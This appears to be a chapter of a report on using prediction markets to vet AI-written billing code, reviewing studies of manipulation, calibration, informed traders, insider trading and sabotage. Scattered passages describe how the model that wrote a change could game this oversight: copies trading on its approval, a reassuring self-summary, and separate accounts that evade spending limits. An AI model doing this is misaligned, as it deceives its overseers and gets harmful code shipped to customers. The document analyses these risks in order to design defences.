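Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well other traders correct a false price. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website whose users bet a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Each market was randomly assigned one of three treatments: the researchers bought "yes" until the price had risen by five percentage points, bought "no" until it had fallen by five, or did nothing. They skipped any market where moving the price would have cost more than about two dollars' worth of the currency. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

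| Time since the trade | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders undid much less of the manipulation than Rasooly and Rozzi had expected, and their theoretical model suggests why. They simulated 11 traders with differing opinions and limited money, and pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.55. Traders who thought the new price too high bet against it. But because they disliked risk, they stopped early, and only about 40% of the push had disappeared when trading settled. If traders also treat the price as evidence and revise their opinions towards it, even more of the push remains.

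Some markets resisted better than others:

| Feature of the market | Share undone after a week, with the feature | Share undone without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Some trading in the previous day | 51% | 19% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, and these features were not randomly assigned, so something else about the markets could explain the pattern. The pattern fits the model, in which traders with an outside estimate rely less on the price. But even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, the price recovered from only 37% of the push in a week.

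Real money made little difference. In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 of these prices up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups shrank but remained on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, traders undid 43% of the change, compared with 51% in the play-money markets.

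Manifold's prices can be well calibrated on average even if individual prices are easy to move. A rise of five percentage points would lift a change priced at 0.67 over a release threshold of 0.7. Rasooly and Rozzi think a real manipulator could do better than they did by betting repeatedly and varying the amounts. They also suspect that a very large push would fade faster, because other traders would find the new price implausible.

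### Bets that changed nothing

Earlier experiments had mostly found that manipulation fails. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, before the race. The odds moved visibly compared with those of similar horses, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. This tests whether a false signal attracts followers, but not whether other bettors would have corrected the odds if Camerer had left the money in. Rasooly and Rozzi add that racegoers probably agreed roughly on what the odds should be, which in their model makes a price much harder to move.

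During the 2000 presidential election, Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, made random investments on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, and left the money in. These investments made up about 2% of all trading, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within hours. But the experiment had only 15 bets on two linked markets, so it could easily have missed a small lasting effect like the one found in the study of 817 markets.

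Early laboratory markets also withstood manipulation. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders received a bonus that grew with the typical trading price. The other traders knew that this group wanted to raise prices, and allowed for it. *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* describes a later experiment in which outsiders watched the prices and forecast what an asset was worth, while some traders earned more if the forecasts matched a target. Those traders tried to move prices, but this did not make the forecasts less accurate.

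Hanson argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) model a market in which the other traders do not know what price the manipulator is aiming for. Greater uncertainty about this target can raise the average accuracy of prices, because it raises the profits of informed traders. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that manipulators trade for reasons unrelated to the truth, and that their losses attract better-informed traders.

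In the billing market, however, traders would earn the manipulator's money by correcting the price rather than by reading the modules. Suppose everyone agrees on 0.8 and a manipulator pushes the price to 0.95. A trader who recognises the push can expect to earn about 14 by moving the price back, without reading any files. Reading two unread modules first adds about 1 to that, the same as it would have added without the manipulator. In models like Hanson and Oprea's, informed traders can hide their orders among the manipulator's, and so trade more before the price moves against them. They can't do this with an automated market maker, because it changes the price by the same rule whoever is trading.

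### A manipulator with a third of the money

The manipulators in the early laboratory markets had fairly weak incentives, because they bore their own trading losses and each would have preferred to let another manipulator take the losses. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) deliberately gave their manipulator strong advantages. Eight traders each received a clue about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each clue was right two times out of three. Forecasters watched the trading and invested according to what they thought the asset was worth. In most rounds of one session, the market also included a single manipulator who knew the true value, held a third of the money in the market, earned more the worse the forecasters did, and did not bear any trading losses.

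In two sessions without manipulators, the correlations between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues were 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so the price carried practically no information. Forecasters new to such markets did worse than guessing because they tended to invest in the wrong side. There was only one session of each kind, so the exact figures mean little, but the drop in correlation is hard to dismiss.

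The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active. The expected loss of 22 in the billing market is based on a price that starts at the true probability. If other traders often misprice the claim, a manipulator with better information can profit from their mistakes while misleading the company.

The results therefore seem to differ from the earlier laboratory results mostly because of what the manipulator had and what the other traders knew. In the 2006 experiment, traders could discount a bias whose direction they knew, but in the later one they did not know whether a manipulator was active in a given round, and the manipulators used no consistent tactic. Some pushed prices away from the truth, while others accepted every offer and kept the price flat. The billing company would face conditions like those in the later experiment if copies of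 the model that wrote the change could also trade on it. Those copies might well know more about the change's faults than any reviewer, and a large enough reward for approval would outweigh any loss on the bets.

Deck and colleagues found that one source of information survived the manipulation, the offers to buy or sell that nobody had yet accepted. These offers still reflected what honest traders believed, because the manipulators made only 22% of offers, though they took part in 57% of trades. The forecasters who earned the most watched these offers and ignored the price. A company that uses an automated market maker loses this clue, since people trade directly with the program and leave no waiting offers. It could still watch for heavy trading, since rounds averaged 26 trades with a manipulator and 16 without.

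### Attacks on an election market

On 15 October 2004, a trader tried to make George W. Bush look likely to lose the presidential election by selling contracts on his re-election on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. The price fell from 54 to 10 (on a scale of 100) in about three minutes, and the exchange later confirmed that a single trader's sales were responsible. Rhode and Strumpf put the investment at about $20,000. The trader would have lost more than a tenth of that by buying the contracts back immediately, and anyone who kept the bet against Bush until he won lost the whole stake.

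Rhode and Strumpf found that the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level five minutes after the attack began. The effect of a smaller attack on 13 September, which lowered the price by 13 points in 14 minutes, took about 45 minutes longer to wear off. The smaller attack might have made money, but they estimate a gain of at most 4%.

Conditions were good for correcting the price, because the market had attracted more than $15 million in trades, people were watching it continuously, and anyone could compare the price with the polls. Still, Rhode and Strumpf hesitate to call the October attack a failure, because it received wide press coverage, including in a newspaper where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

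Distorting a price for five minutes can also be enough if a computer acts on that price. If a company automatically merges any code change whose closing price is above 0.95, a manipulator knows exactly when to trade. Using the average price over a day would be safer, because the manipulator would have to keep the price wrong for most of that time while other traders tried to correct it.

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, made a similar change to how it settles very short bets on cryptocurrency prices. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that traders who held these contracts also traded the cryptocurrency itself just before settlement, to move the price that decided who got paid. Settling on an average over time sharply reduced this manipulation. In the billing market, the judge's verdict decides who gets paid, so a manipulator who can sway the judge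 doesn't need to lose money trading at a false price.

Manipulation doesn't always require a trade. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reported experts' fears that people would go to extreme lengths to sway the markets and that voters would trust the odds too much. Allyn (2026), in *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms*, describes a stunt with invented polling that may not have been aimed at the markets but shows how someone might try to manipulate them. A model that writes a reassuring summary of its own code is well placed to manipulate a market in the same way. If honest traders believe the summary, they will raise the price with their own money, and the model spends nothing.

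### When managers stop trusting the price

A false price does harm only if somebody acts on it, so one defence is for decision-makers to distrust prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, measured how much decision-makers lose through this distrust. In each round, one of three possibilities was true. Four of the eight traders learned that one of the wrong possibilities was false, and the other four learned that the second wrong possibility was false, so together they had enough information to identify the truth. Four managers then looked at the prices and voted on what to do. The right policy earned each manager 400 points, a wrong one lost them 400, and a safe option earned them 100 whatever the truth was.

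In some rounds, two of the traders would earn 1,000 if the managers chose a policy those traders knew was wrong. In half the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators being present.

| Manipulators in the market | What the managers knew | Highest price was on the truth | Managers who followed the highest price |
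|---|---|---|---|
| No | There were none | 93% | 89% |
| No | There might be some | 95% | 76% |
| Yes | There were some | 75% | 59% |
| Yes | There might be some | 68% | 58% |

In the second row, nobody manipulated the market and the prices were as good as ever. Managers would have earned an average of 374 points a round by always following the prices, but their actual votes earned only 237. They lost more than a third of the points they could have earned solely because they suspected manipulation.

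When manipulators were present, following the highest price would still have paid more on average than the safe option. The managers' actual votes were worth less than the safe option because many managers voted against the market instead of ignoring it. They seemed to have some sense of which markets to believe, since they followed prices most often in the four sessions where manipulated prices stayed informative throughout.

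The obvious remedy, releasing whatever the market favours without leaving the decision to the managers, works in this experiment partly because a wrong policy loses no more than a right one gains. A manager therefore needs to be only 62.5% sure to prefer acting over the safe option. Releasing code that charges customers twice could easily lose ten times what a sound change gains. If the loss in the experiment were 4,000 instead of 400, a manager would need to be about 93% sure. The manipulated markets gave far less certainty than that, and even the clean ones would barely have justified acting. A company in this position is right to distrust a manipulated price, but distrusting a clean one is an expensive mistake.

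### A thousand obscure prices

The markets that corrected false prices best had many traders, frequent trading or an independent estimate of the right answer. Presidential election markets have all three. But if a model produces a thousand code changes a month, hardly any of them will attract many traders, and no other website will forecast whether a particular change has a serious fault.

Most of these markets would have fewer traders than any in the Manifold experiment, which excluded markets with fewer than ten. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices recovered less from manipulation when there were fewer traders. The manipulator can also choose which of the thousand markets to attack, whereas the honest traders have to watch all of them.

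A larger subsidy would help, but it has to cover every market, so most of the extra money would protect changes that nobody wanted to manipulate. Suppose the market opens at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.95. Someone who knows that a change is faulty would gain 1,000 from its release. With b = 100, pushing the price up to the threshold costs them about 139. To raise that cost to 1,000, the company has to increase b to about 720. If traders then establish the truth about every change, the company should expect to pay about 360 per change, or 360,000 a month, compared with 50,000 a month at b = 100.

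AI traders could easily supply the missing activity, since a program can monitor many markets that people would find too dull to follow. However, Manifold already had many automated traders, and the effects of pushing prices there still lasted for weeks. Copies of one model would also tend to misjudge the same changes, and if they treat the current price as evidence, they will leave a false price roughly unchanged.

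The company might instead limit how much each trader can spend. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates markets with one very rich trader and finds that the size and duration of the distortion depend on that trader's share of the money and on how readily the others follow the crowd. Older exchanges such as Iowa's capped each person's stake at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

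With b = 100 and a limit of 100 per trader, a manipulator could raise the price of the billing change from 0.80 only to 0.93, just short of the 0.95 threshold. Omar, who has found the double payment, could still lower it to 0.29, far enough to block the release. But the limit works only if the company knows who is trading. Two copies of the same model with separate accounts could together push the price past the threshold.

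Providing an outside estimate may be easier than attracting a crowd of traders. Before trading opens, the company could put the question to a decomposition tree and publish the answer, so that traders can compare their opinions with something other than the price. If the tree's estimate is 0.8 and the price suddenly jumps to 0.95, they have a reason to question the jump.

But the same estimate would make it harder for Omar to keep the price down. The tree that missed the late reply from the bank reported no serious fault, so traders who trusted it would treat a fall to 0.1 as an attack and buy the price back up. Rasooly and Rozzi's trades were random, so undoing them was always the right response, and their experiment cannot show whether the markets that resisted best would also have resisted someone who was right. Unlike a manipulator, Omar can show the other traders a line of code as evidence.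 The company could require evidence from anyone who moves a price by more than, say, 20 points, and have the judge check the claim whenever other traders dispute it.

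## How well calibrated real-money prediction markets are

A price can mislead the billing company even when nobody is manipulating it. If the company merges every change priced above 0.95, it assumes that such changes are sound at least 95% of the time. A market is calibrated if claims at every price prove true as often as the price implies, so that claims priced at 0.30, for example, prove true 30% of the time. One outcome can't show whether a price was calibrated, so researchers group many settled contracts by price and compare the average price in each group with the share that paid out.

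### Calibration and accuracy

Suppose the company's judge audits 1,000 changes and finds serious faults in 50 of them. Before the audits, people traded contracts that pay 1 if the judge finds a serious fault. The table compares three sets of prices that the trading might have produced.

| Prices | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Faults among the 100 highest-priced changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
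| Uniform: 0.05 for every change | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | about 5, since all prices are equal |
| Sharp: 0.40 for 100 changes (40 faulty), 0.011 for the rest (10 faulty) | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0339 | 40 |
| Timid: 0.20 and 0.03 for the same two groups | 0.0043 | 0.0136 | 0.0382 | 40 |

The Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between a price and how often claims at that price come true, so it is 0 for a calibrated market. Resolution measures how far those frequencies differ from the overall rate at which claims come true, which is 5% here. Uncertainty depends only on that overall rate and equals 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475.

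The uniform prices are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good changes from bad ones. The timid prices are miscalibrated, but the judge finds as many faults using them as using the sharp prices. A company that uses prices only to choose what to audit can therefore tolerate poor calibration. It needs good calibration when it compares a price with a fixed threshold or weighs the chance of a fault against the damage it would cause.

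In real trading, too, the best-calibrated prices are not always the most accurate. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared six subjects on Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. Political prices were the worst calibrated, missing the observed frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.8 points for sports. Yet they also had the best Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185 for sports, because they differed much more between events that happened and events that didn't. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that markets which forecast well overall may still have poorly calibrated prices near 0 and 1.

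### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where they could, the price on each of the ten days before that. Counting both sides of every trade gave them 313,972 prices. Higher-priced contracts generally won more often. The average gap between price and outcome shrank each day as closing approached and fell steeply on the last day.

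Cheap contracts won far less often than their prices implied. Buyers lost over 60% of their money on average on contracts that cost 10 cents or less and paid a dollar if they won, but made a small profit on contracts that cost more than 50 cents. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it at every length of time before closing that they examined, though it was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

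They summarise the bias with a straight line, in which a contract's average profit in cents is 0.034 times its price minus 1.736. By this line, a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time, so its buyer loses 31% on average. The trader on the other side pays 95 cents and gains 1.6% on average. Those two returns average about −15% because the 5-cent and 95-cent stakes count equally, although the two traders together have lost nothing. For the same reason, the average return across all contracts was −20% before fees, even though the traders only passed money to one another.

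On Kalshi, one trader, the maker, posts an offer and another, the taker, accepts it. Makers lost an average of 9.64%, and takers lost 31.46%, including a fee that only they paid at the time. Makers ask for a better price but risk finding no one to trade with. In Bürgi and colleagues' model, takers have more extreme opinions and will pay extra to be sure of getting their bet. That difference alone would give makers their best returns on cheap contracts, but makers lost money on them. The model fits the data only if traders also overestimate small chances. In the researchers' preferred version, the average trader thinks an event with a true chance of 5% has about a 9% chance.

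The billing market replaces the makers with an automated market maker and charges no fee, so reviewers would avoid some of the takers' losses. But the market maker doesn't correct their tendency to overestimate small chances. Another trader could correct the price, but would earn very little. With the market maker's constant b at 100, moving a price from 0.05 to a correct 0.034 earns an expected 0.30, while a reviewer who is certain of a fault can earn up to 300 by pushing the same price towards 1. The market therefore pays far more for finding a fault than for distinguishing a 3% risk from a 5% risk.

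For a severe fault, that distinction can affect whether the company should release the change. If charging customers twice costs 24 times what a sound change gains, the company should release a change only when the chance of this fault is below 4%. It would therefore block a change whose fault contract costs 5 cents. With a bias like Kalshi's, the real chance would be 3.4%, and the company should have released the change. This error causes some delay, while an error in the other direction would let through faults that the company meant to stop.

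### A bias that changes direction

Trading on Polymarket shows that the company can't count on the safer kind of error. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used records of 588 million Polymarket trades between November 2022 and March 2026. Its result for purchases below 10 cents depended on the averaging method.

| Method of averaging | Return on purchases | How often they paid out, compared with the price |
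|---|---|---|
| Pool all purchases | −19.3% | 0.23 points less often |
| Give every contract equal weight | −6.3% | 0.24 points more often |
| Give every group of related contracts equal weight | +4.1% | 0.20 points more often |

The returns look dramatic because they are small errors divided by small prices. Errors in the cheapest contracts produce the largest percentage losses, so contracts could lose money on average while paying out slightly more often than their prices implied. The pooled return is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of −47% to +8%.

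A group of related contracts might cover an election, with one contract per candidate. Purchases at low prices tended to have worse returns in groups with many contracts, which is why the sign changes when every group counts equally. The company would create a large group if it opened a separate contract on each of the 64 modules.

The pattern also differed by subject. Cheap contracts on politics and cryptocurrency lost money whether the researchers pooled purchases or weighted contracts equally. Cheap sports contracts made money under both methods, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. Nobody knows which of these subjects contracts on faults in AI-written code would most resemble.

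Some severe faults happen only when several things go wrong together, as when module 12 retries a payment early and the bank replies late. The nearest equivalent on Kalshi is a parlay, a bet that pays only if several results all occur. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that parlays on different games cost systematically more than the product of the prices of their parts.

### Subject, time and trade size

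Le's study covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, and measures calibration with a formula that can also correct a price:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the price and q is the estimated probability that the claim is true. The constant a measures a general lean towards "yes" or "no", like the optimism of the replication markets. The slope b is unrelated to the market maker's constant. When a is 0, a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so bets on unlikely events cost too much and bets on likely ones too little. Le calls this underconfidence. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme.

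| Subject on Kalshi | Slope, last hour | Slope, 12–24 hours before | Slope, 2–7 days before | Slope, over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

If a is 0, a political contract at 70 cents a few days before it resolves has about an 83% chance of paying out, while a weather contract at 70 cents in its last hour has about a 64% chance. Political prices were also underconfident on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.45. Le suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions may keep political prices near 50 cents, and that weather traders may overreact to new forecasts, but the data can't confirm either explanation.

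Political prices on Kalshi were more compressed in trades of over 100 contracts than in trades of a single contract. The slopes differed by 0.53 on average when Le compared trades made at similar times before resolution. After Le allowed for trades on the same event being related, the plausible range for the difference was wide but stayed above zero, from 0.12 to 1.80. On Polymarket the estimated difference was 0.28, and it could easily have been zero once Le allowed for trades in the same market being related. Sports showed no clear effect on either platform. The evidence is too uneven to support a general rule about large trades, but it counts against trusting a price more because someone staked a lot on it.

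### Late settlement and little trading

Prices on distant events are less reliable partly because a bet ties up money. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket contract that paid a dollar if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. For months it cost around 96 cents. A buyer could expect to gain about 4.2%, but only by locking up the money for most of the year, so traders could be nearly certain of the outcome and still be unwilling to pay more. Near-certain contracts tend to look more underpriced the longer they have left to run. When Gebele and Matthes estimated how much traders discount a delayed payment and adjusted prices accordingly, between 48% and 88% of this tendency disappeared.

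The company can largely avoid this problem by auditing soon after trading closes, or by paying interest on deposits. Kalshi's prices also become more accurate as closing approaches, but the company can't so easily reproduce that improvement. Much of it probably comes from the event getting nearer, since a forecast of Tuesday's temperature is better on Monday night than on the previous Friday. A code change has no such date, so traders will know more by closing only if someone has read more of the code. Kalshi's closing prices are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy the company should expect, and its prices from a week or a month before an event are a better one.

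Little trading seems to make calibration worse. In an undergraduate thesis on Kalshi, Smole (2025) found that most markets were well calibrated near expiry, but low-volume markets were substantially worse at longer horizons. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that Kalshi beat the leading poll-based models in the 2024 presidential race, in all seven battleground states and across 19 Senate races. The battleground states all went the same way, so they amount to fewer than seven independent tests. Kalshi did worse than a poll-based model in 24 House districts, where people traded less than $250,000 in total. Its Brier score there was 0.241, barely better than quoting 50% for every district, while the model's was 0.192.

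However, more trading does not reliably improve calibration. Bürgi and colleagues found the favourite–longshot bias at every level of trading volume, and it was only slightly stronger in the least-traded fifth of contracts. On Polymarket, cheap purchases lost 29% in the markets with the most previous trading and between 4% and 7% in the rest. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds smaller forecasting errors in markets with a wide gap between buying and selling prices, which is usually a sign of thin trading. It attributes this to obscure questions attracting specialists and few casual bettors.

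*Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a similar result from Clinton and Huang's study of the 2024 elections. PredictIt, a small exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, beat chance in 93% of its markets, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for the much larger Polymarket. But the exchanges offered different questions, and this measure counts all correct forecasts equally, however confident they were.

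These findings leave some hope for a small market of reviewers who know the code. But even the thinly traded markets in these studies are large compared with the company's. Bürgi and colleagues excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, and the median stake in the rest was about $9,000. Ruth and Omar, the two reviewers who traded on the billing change, put in about 300 between them.

### Correcting the price of a rare fault

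The company can correct a regular bias in a market's prices with a formula like Le's, but only after it has settled enough cases of the same kind. To tell whether faults priced at 5% occur 5% of the time or, as on Kalshi, 3.4% of the time, it needs about 740 audited changes priced near 5%, enough to separate the two rates by two standard errors. A judge who audits 2% of a thousand changes a month would take about three years to check that many, even if every audited change had that price. By then the company would be using a different model, which might make different mistakes.

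Borrowing the correction from another market is unlikely to work. Le's statistical model of the slopes fitted the six subjects well, but it predicted poorly when Le estimated each subject from the others. About half the variation in the slopes was noise once Le allowed for related trades. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where a rare fault would trade and where the company has set its release threshold.

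Planted faults, which the company might already use to check its reviewers' effort, would supply settled cases faster. But the correction would apply to the model's own faults only if traders found them as hard to recognise as the planted ones.

All of these corrections also assume the judge's verdict is correct. If the company's judge misses a third of serious faults, a perfectly calibrated price of 0.02 corresponds to a 3% chance that a fault exists, and more audits by the same judge will never reveal the difference.

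## What informed traders are paid for and what they can distort

Once enough bets have settled, a company can correct a biased price, but the correction can't add knowledge the traders never had. To gain that knowledge, traders have to read the code, and somebody has to pay for their time. On a public exchange, the money comes largely from traders who lose. A market for checking billing code would attract few people who bet for fun, so the company would have to pay instead. The best-informed trader in that market might be the model that wrote the code.

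### Why rational people would refuse to bet

Suppose Ruth and Omar start with the same beliefs about a billing change, each reads a different part of it, and both trade only to make money. Omar offers to sell Ruth "yes" contracts at 0.80. Even if her reading suggests they are worth 0.85, she has to ask what he has seen that makes him want to sell. Each can gain only what the other loses, so they can't both come out ahead on average across all the situations in which both would accept the trade, and whoever expects to lose will refuse.

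The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982. As Crane and Strumpf summarise it, rational traders who start from the same beliefs will not trade.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related problem in 1980. If prices revealed everything that informed traders know, people could learn it from the prices without doing any research. Nobody would then pay for research, and prices would have no information to reveal. Prices therefore have to stay wrong enough to reward the people who correct them.

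Public markets avoid both problems because some people trade for fun, out of loyalty or from overconfidence. Economists call them noise traders. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* describes how they push prices away from the right values, but also how informed trading pays less without them, so people stop collecting information.

In the billing market, the automated market maker takes their place, at the company's expense. It pays Ruth only for moving the price from where she found it, so a reviewer who copies her afterwards earns nothing. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions to compare this kind of market with an auction in which traders deal with one another. The market maker's prices were more accurate, especially on questions with little trading.

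### What the subsidy would cost

A reviewer who reads two unread modules can expect to earn about 0.0101 times the market maker's constant b, or about 1 when b is 100. If the reading takes an hour and the reviewer values an hour at 60, b has to rise to about 5,900 to make the reading worthwhile. If reviewers then keep reading until they know whether the change has a fault, the company should expect to pay about 0.50 times b, or about 3,000. Hiring 32 reviewers to read two modules each, at 60 per reviewer, would cost 1,920.

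The market costs more because it overpays the later reviewers. Each time a reviewer reads two modules and finds nothing, the price of "yes" rises a little, so a fault found late moves the price further. The first reviewer expects to earn 60 for an hour's work, and the last expects about 270.

| Chance of a serious fault | b needed | Expected subsidy | Most the company can lose on one change | Cost of hiring 32 reviewers |
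|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5,900 | 3,000 | 9,500 | 1,920 |
| 2% | 24,400 | 2,400 | 95,600 | 1,920 |

These figures apply when the judge audits every change. If the judge audited 2% of changes and the stakes were fifty times larger, the company could lose about 476,000 on a single change in the first row.

They also assume that no two reviewers read the same modules. The price doesn't show what earlier traders read, so reviewers could easily repeat one another's work. If 32 reviewers each picked one of the 32 pairs at random, they would leave about 36% of the pairs unread. A reviewer who might be repeating someone else's work would also want a larger reward for starting.

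The market is much better value when somebody already knows the answer. At b = 100, the company expects to pay no more than about 50 per change, while a tax specialist who recognises a rounding error at a glance could collect up to 161 for it. This suggests hiring people to do the reading and keeping a small market open for anyone who already knows something relevant.

### Who moves prices on public exchanges

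Crane and Strumpf obtained records of every trade in Kalshi's election markets in the month before the 2024 American election.

| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

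A tiny group did most of the trading and was the only group to make money. But about two-thirds of its election bets were on Republicans, who did well that year. One election isn't enough to tell whether these traders knew more or just happened to favor the party that did well.

Roberto Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a better method to separate skill from luck among 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes it. For each account, the researchers kept the events, prices, amounts and times of its bets but randomly switched which side it had taken, and repeated this 10,000 times. They called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions, and 3.14% of accounts passed.

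Up to 5% of accounts could pass such a test by luck, so the share that passed proves little by itself. The stronger evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one random portion of events passed again on the rest. The comparable figure in studies of mutual-fund managers is about 10%. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, concludes that about 3% of accounts produce most of the accuracy in prices, and that the majority's losses pay for that accuracy.

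Other evidence gives less support to the idea of a skilled elite. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets* that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. Users' results persisted only modestly from month to month, and Akey and colleagues warn that even this persistence may be due to which accounts were in the sample.

Heavy trading also doesn't prove that someone is well informed. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that 1% of Polymarket accounts supplied 79.2% of the money, but cautions that being willing to risk money is not evidence of knowledge. The Pew Research Center found that among people who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% made a similar amount.

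If the billing market worked like Polymarket, its accuracy would depend on 3% of its participants, or about one person in a group of 32 reviewers.

### Betting on secrets

The best-informed traders sometimes know things they were supposed to keep secret. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who allegedly helped plan the raid, had opened a Polymarket account eight days earlier. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he staked about $33,000 on 13 bets about Venezuela and made about $410,000.

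Prosecutors charged the soldier in April. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives, had never before brought insider-trading charges over contracts of this kind. Cohen's *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* (2026) reported that his trial was due to open on 7 December.

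He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers argue that the information was already public. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) explains that the jury must also decide whether the trades were ordinary bets or "swaps", a type of financial contract covered by insider-trading law. Polymarket says it flagged his trading to the authorities and helped investigators.

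A second case is closer to the company's situation. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that a former Google engineer is accused of using Google's confidential information to make over $1.2 million on Polymarket.

Nobody knows how common insider trading is. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Mitts and Ofir that flagged 210,718 suspicious combinations of account and market, with total profits of about $143 million. But that study treated high profits as one sign of inside information, so it must have flagged some traders who were just lucky. Akey and colleagues examined Polymarket's most successful accounts and thought insider trading was unlikely to explain the biggest winners' profits.

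Insiders can make prices more accurate because they bring facts that nobody else has. crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that in Gomez-Cram and colleagues' data, accounts suspected of insider trading moved prices faster than others, though only in isolated events. But the Maduro bets suggest that an insider who has little money or is afraid of attracting attention may leave most of the price's error uncorrected. A profit of $410,000 on $33,000 fits an average price of about 7 cents per contract, so the price must have stayed low while the trader was buying.

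Nechepurenko proposes a way to measure this:

share revealed early = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If a contract opened at 0.05, stood at 0.15 when the news broke, and eventually paid 1, the score would be 0.10/0.95, or about 11%.

The argument against insiders is that other people pay for the improvement in prices. Someone who keeps losing to better-informed traders will eventually stop trading. Bets can also expose information that should stay secret. Maduro could have learned of the raid from a price accurate enough to predict it.

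Secrecy matters less to the billing company, which wants to hear about any fault. But it could still lose the input of its other reviewers. Suppose Omar knows of a fault and has lowered the price to 0.3. Ruth reads two clean modules, thinks the price is far too low, buys "yes" and loses money. After a few such losses, she will sensibly leave the price alone, even when the person who moved it was wrong.

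The market could also discourage cooperation, because an engineer who would otherwise tell the team about a fault has a reason to keep quiet until trading opens.

Traders also have a reason to steal the list of changes that the judge will audit. If the company refunds bets on unaudited changes, a manipulator who has seen the list can push up the prices of those changes at no cost. The company therefore chooses which changes to audit only after trading has closed.

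### Traders who can change the outcome

A trader can also create the fault and bet on it. Suppose an engineer plants a serious fault in module 23 and buys "no" contracts while the price of "yes" is 0.80. The engineer can make up to 161 with b = 100, and about 9,500 with b = 5,900, the value needed to pay for an hour's reading. A subsidy large enough to make honest research worthwhile therefore also rewards sabotage.

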